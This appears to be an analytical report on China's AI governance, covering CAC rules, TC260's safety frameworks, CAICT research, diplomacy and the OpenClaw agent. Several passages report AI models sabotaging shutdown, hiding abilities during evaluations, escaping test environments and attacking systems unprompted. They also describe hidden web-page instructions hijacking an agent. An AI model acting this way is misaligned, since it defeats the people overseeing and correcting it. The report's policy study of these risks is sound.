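The CAC has the most direct power over AI companies. According to *China Cyberspace*, 988 generative AI services had completed the CAC's filing procedure by 30 June 2026, and another 598 applications or functions had completed a separate registration. In March 2025 the CAC and other departments issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, together with a mandatory national standard. Rules on humanlike AI, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover addiction and the protection of minors.

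The Cybersecurity Law ranks above these regulations. In October 2025, legislators added its AI provisions as a new Article 20, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article covers research, risk monitoring and ethical norms. A second paragraph provides for the use of AI against security risks, which 未来网's *AI越“聪明”,网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) describes as using AI to govern AI. These are mostly tasks for the state. The article gives regulators a statutory basis, but companies' duties are still set out mainly in the CAC's regulations.

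The CAC's enforcement deals largely with what people publish. In September 2026 it announced results from the second phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, which concentrated on false information and impersonation. According to Sun Ruiting (2026), in *筑牢国家网络安全屏障*, it had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC can therefore act on a scale that a public warning cannot match. The totals are not broken down by type of harm, so it is unclear how much of the material was fraud and how much was political rumour, the ministry's first concern.

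### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The CAC's broader thinking on AI risk appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, has issued a version each year since 2024. The Framework lists risks and countermeasures and has no legal force, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered it a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed on state television's *新闻1+1* in September 2026, said regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies. A company that ignores it may therefore fare worse when regulators assess it.

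TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divided risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model inventing facts or learning from data that an attacker has poisoned. Application risks come from the use of AI, including misuse by criminals. The distinction helps to assign responsibility, because a developer can repair a model but has less control over how customers use it.

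Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2025, added "derivative" risks, which are AI's wider effects on areas such as employment and ethics. It also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told China Daily that the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. TC260 also rewrote its safety guidelines to cover an AI system's whole life cycle, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

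TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. The framework's main new subject is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It has separate headings for agents, for robots and other "embodied" AI, and for AI's impact on cybersecurity. One appendix covers how to manage the risks of agents, and another explains how to grade risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

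Loss of control now appears in all three classes of risk:

- **Inherent risk.** A model may break rules to finish a task, acquire permissions without authorisation or deceive its testers. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during evaluations, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.
- **Application risk.** An agent with a legitimate task may start a cyberattack on its own initiative because the attack helps it to finish.
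- **Derivative risk.** AI as a whole may escape human control. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction may exceed what people can predict or manage.

TC260 differs most clearly from the Ministry of State Security in its scenario of a self-directed cyberattack. In Chen's account of automated hacking, a hostile state or criminal gang gives the order, whereas in TC260's scenario nobody gives one, so a counterintelligence service has no adversary to find. The defence is to restrict what the agent may do, monitor it and be able to stop it.

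TC260's concern about loss of control has not yet led to routine testing. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, acknowledged that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His centre helped to draft version 3.0. TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority" and proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products and make mistakes under supervision. Like Chen, it does not propose slowing AI development.

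### The industry ministry and CAICT

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) must both promote AI and set standards for it. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), describes safety largely as a problem of adoption. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) argues that unsolved safety problems have become a serious obstacle to AI's benefits, and offers companies a plan for managing risk during development, deployment and use.

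CAICT's evidence is more technical than the state security ministry's. In its own tests, language models produced false or invented content in more than 10 per cent of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 per cent. CAICT also covers loss of control, citing an experiment by Palisade Research, an American research group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being explicitly told to allow it.

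CAICT distinguishes attackers by skill. It expects ordinary users to trick models with plain language and expert hackers to automate more sophisticated attacks. Its chapter on the industry's main challenges does not mention foreign intelligence agencies. The omission makes sense because its readers are companies, which have to fix a vulnerability whoever might exploit it.

CAICT relies heavily on cooperation. It drafted the AI Safety Commitments, published in December 2024. By the time of CAICT's report, 22 companies had signed them, and in July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying them out. These disclosures let outsiders compare companies' stated practices, but they are weak evidence of safety because each company describes its own conduct. MIIT has stronger tools, including its standards and the rules it issues with other departments, such as those on humanlike AI.

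### China's message abroad

Chinese diplomats speak of AI mainly as a matter of equal rights between countries. The basic text is 中国网信网's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China issued that October. It supports every country's right to develop AI, calls for a larger voice for developing countries, and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chen's 2026 complaint about technological monopoly therefore repeated a position China had taken in public for three years.

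The Initiative also overlaps with the ministry's message in opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, which is close to what Chen calls cognitive warfare. But diplomats present this opposition as a rule for all governments, while Chen presents cognitive warfare as an attack on China's political system. The Initiative says that AI must always remain under human control, so Beijing was using this language abroad before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle.

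The July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai gave these ideas an organisation and a programme. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in the city. Twenty-nine countries signed, according to *China Cyberspace*. The next day the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, and other departments released a cooperation plan with eight lines of action. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry digest, lists them as data, computing power, open-source software, applications, training, common standards, safety governance and ethics. Safety governance is one of the eight, and most of the others concern access to AI. This emphasis will probably appeal to governments that have little AI of their own and worry more about missing its benefits than about foreign spies using it.

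### The "lobster" agents

In 2026, Chinese authorities shared a concern about the open-source agent OpenClaw. Users call it "lobster" after its icon and speak of "raising lobsters" when they run it. Qi (2026) reported in *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* that the cities of Hefei and Shenzhen had adopted policies to support its use. OpenClaw appeals to users because it can carry out tasks for them. Xinmin Weekly (2026) described how one entrepreneur's agent built a website, found and reported a bug in OpenClaw's code, then opened WeChat on his computer to tell his contacts about the site.

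To do this, the program needs extensive access to its owner's computer. A notice on a university website, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, describes the risks. By default, older versions accepted connections from other machines, and more than 340,000 copies worldwide were reachable from the public internet. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page, which the agent may follow when it reads the page. Some add-ons contain malicious code that steals passwords or gives a hacker lasting control. Even without an attacker, the agent may misunderstand its owner and delete important files.

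The three official treatments pick out different parts of this problem:

- **The Ministry of State Security.** Chen listed remote control of the lobster by outsiders under espionage and leaks, alongside the activities of foreign intelligence agencies.
- **The industry ministry.** Its experts pointed to high default permissions and weak security settings, Xinmin Weekly reported. They warned that attackers could steal sensitive data or manipulate transactions. The attacker could be anyone, and the fault lies in how the software is set up.
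- **Framework 3.0.** TC260's categories cover the weaknesses of such agents in general terms. They include excessive permissions, malicious instructions, poisoned tools and misunderstood tasks. The last of these can cause harm with no attacker at all.

These accounts are compatible, and a careful user would need all three, but they suggest different responses. If the main danger is a foreign spy, it makes sense to keep the agent away from sensitive work. If the main danger is a bad default setting, the developer can change it and most users can keep using the agent.

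Civilian departments chose the second course for agents in general. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy on the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* described this as the first time China had systematically treated agents as future digital infrastructure. Four months later, Chen warned about one of the most popular agents. Both positions are orthodox under the formula of coordinating development and security.

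### Xi's objection to overstretching national security

Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 is harder to reconcile with his own doctrine. He said that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI (泛化国家安全概念) and placing their own security above that of others. His doctrine makes AI a field of national security, and in September his minister described AI risks in areas ranging from politics to war. In June the *People's Daily* article *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) had described AI as deeply reshaping the boundaries of national security.

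Officially, Xi was talking about foreign restrictions on technology. Xinhua explained the passage two days later by pointing to developing countries' shortages of computing power, data and skilled people. It argued that artificial technical barriers and the politicisation of scientific cooperation would widen the gap. On this view, Xi was criticising countries that cite security to deny technology to others, and China's domestic precautions are a separate matter.

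This is a convincing interpretation of the speech. Xi mentioned overstretching together with putting one's own security above that of other countries, which is a complaint about relations between states. The interpretation also matches the 2023 Initiative. Chinese scholars make the same distinction. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) accept that AI is deeply embedded in national security and military power, but they criticise the United States for using the security argument to justify controlling chip exports and building alliances that exclude China.

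The answer is weaker as a general principle, because its only test for distinguishing a legitimate security measure from an overstretched one is whether the measure harms other countries. China has difficulty meeting that test consistently. Beijing has itself restricted rare earth exports on national security grounds, and Chen's warnings about foreign AI products, however reasonable for secret work, also favour Chinese suppliers. Zhang Hongshi (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article, supports international cooperation on AI safety on the premise that China protects its national security and development interests. Zhang heads a provincial academy and does not set policy, but Washington could use the same premise equally well.

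Chip controls do more harm than a warning about a foreign chatbot because they can hold back a country's whole AI industry. But Xi's objection, as Xinhua explains it, does not limit how far a government may extend the concept at home.

### Convergence or division of labour

Chen published his article in the CAC's magazine, which suggests that the ministry's and the CAC's views are converging. The timing supports this, since TC260 released Framework 3.0 the next day, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. Chen and TC260 both warn that AI makes cyberattacks easier and more automated, and both count foreign controls on technology as a security risk. TC260 lists export controls under supply chains as an "inherent" risk of AI, although they are a foreign government's trade policy and not a property of the technology.

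The ministry may also have working-level contact with other bodies. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI, lists institutes of the CAC and MIIT and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center among its drafters. Foreign researchers have long linked that centre to the Ministry of State Security. If they are right, the ministry has technical input into some AI standards, though a place on a long list of drafters is weak evidence of influence.

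The evidence for a division of labour is stronger, because it concerns who makes the rules. Five departments issued the regulations on humanlike AI: the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator. Three of them issued the policy on agents. The Ministry of State Security signed neither. 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, lists the CAC's technical centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Research among the drafters of version 3.0 of the AI safety governance framework. Chen himself called for closer coordination among departments, which he would have had less reason to do if they already worked closely together.

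The CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*, shows how far apart the two views remain. In the same week as Chen's article, it published its own review of cybersecurity policy, which opens with a different kind of American threat. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the agent was one of its own models, out of control. According to the magazine, Hugging Face tried to get help from American models, but their safety mechanisms blocked the requests, and it resolved the crisis with an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The account reflects well on Chinese technology, as Chen might have wished, but the threat it describes came from an AI model acting without instructions to attack.
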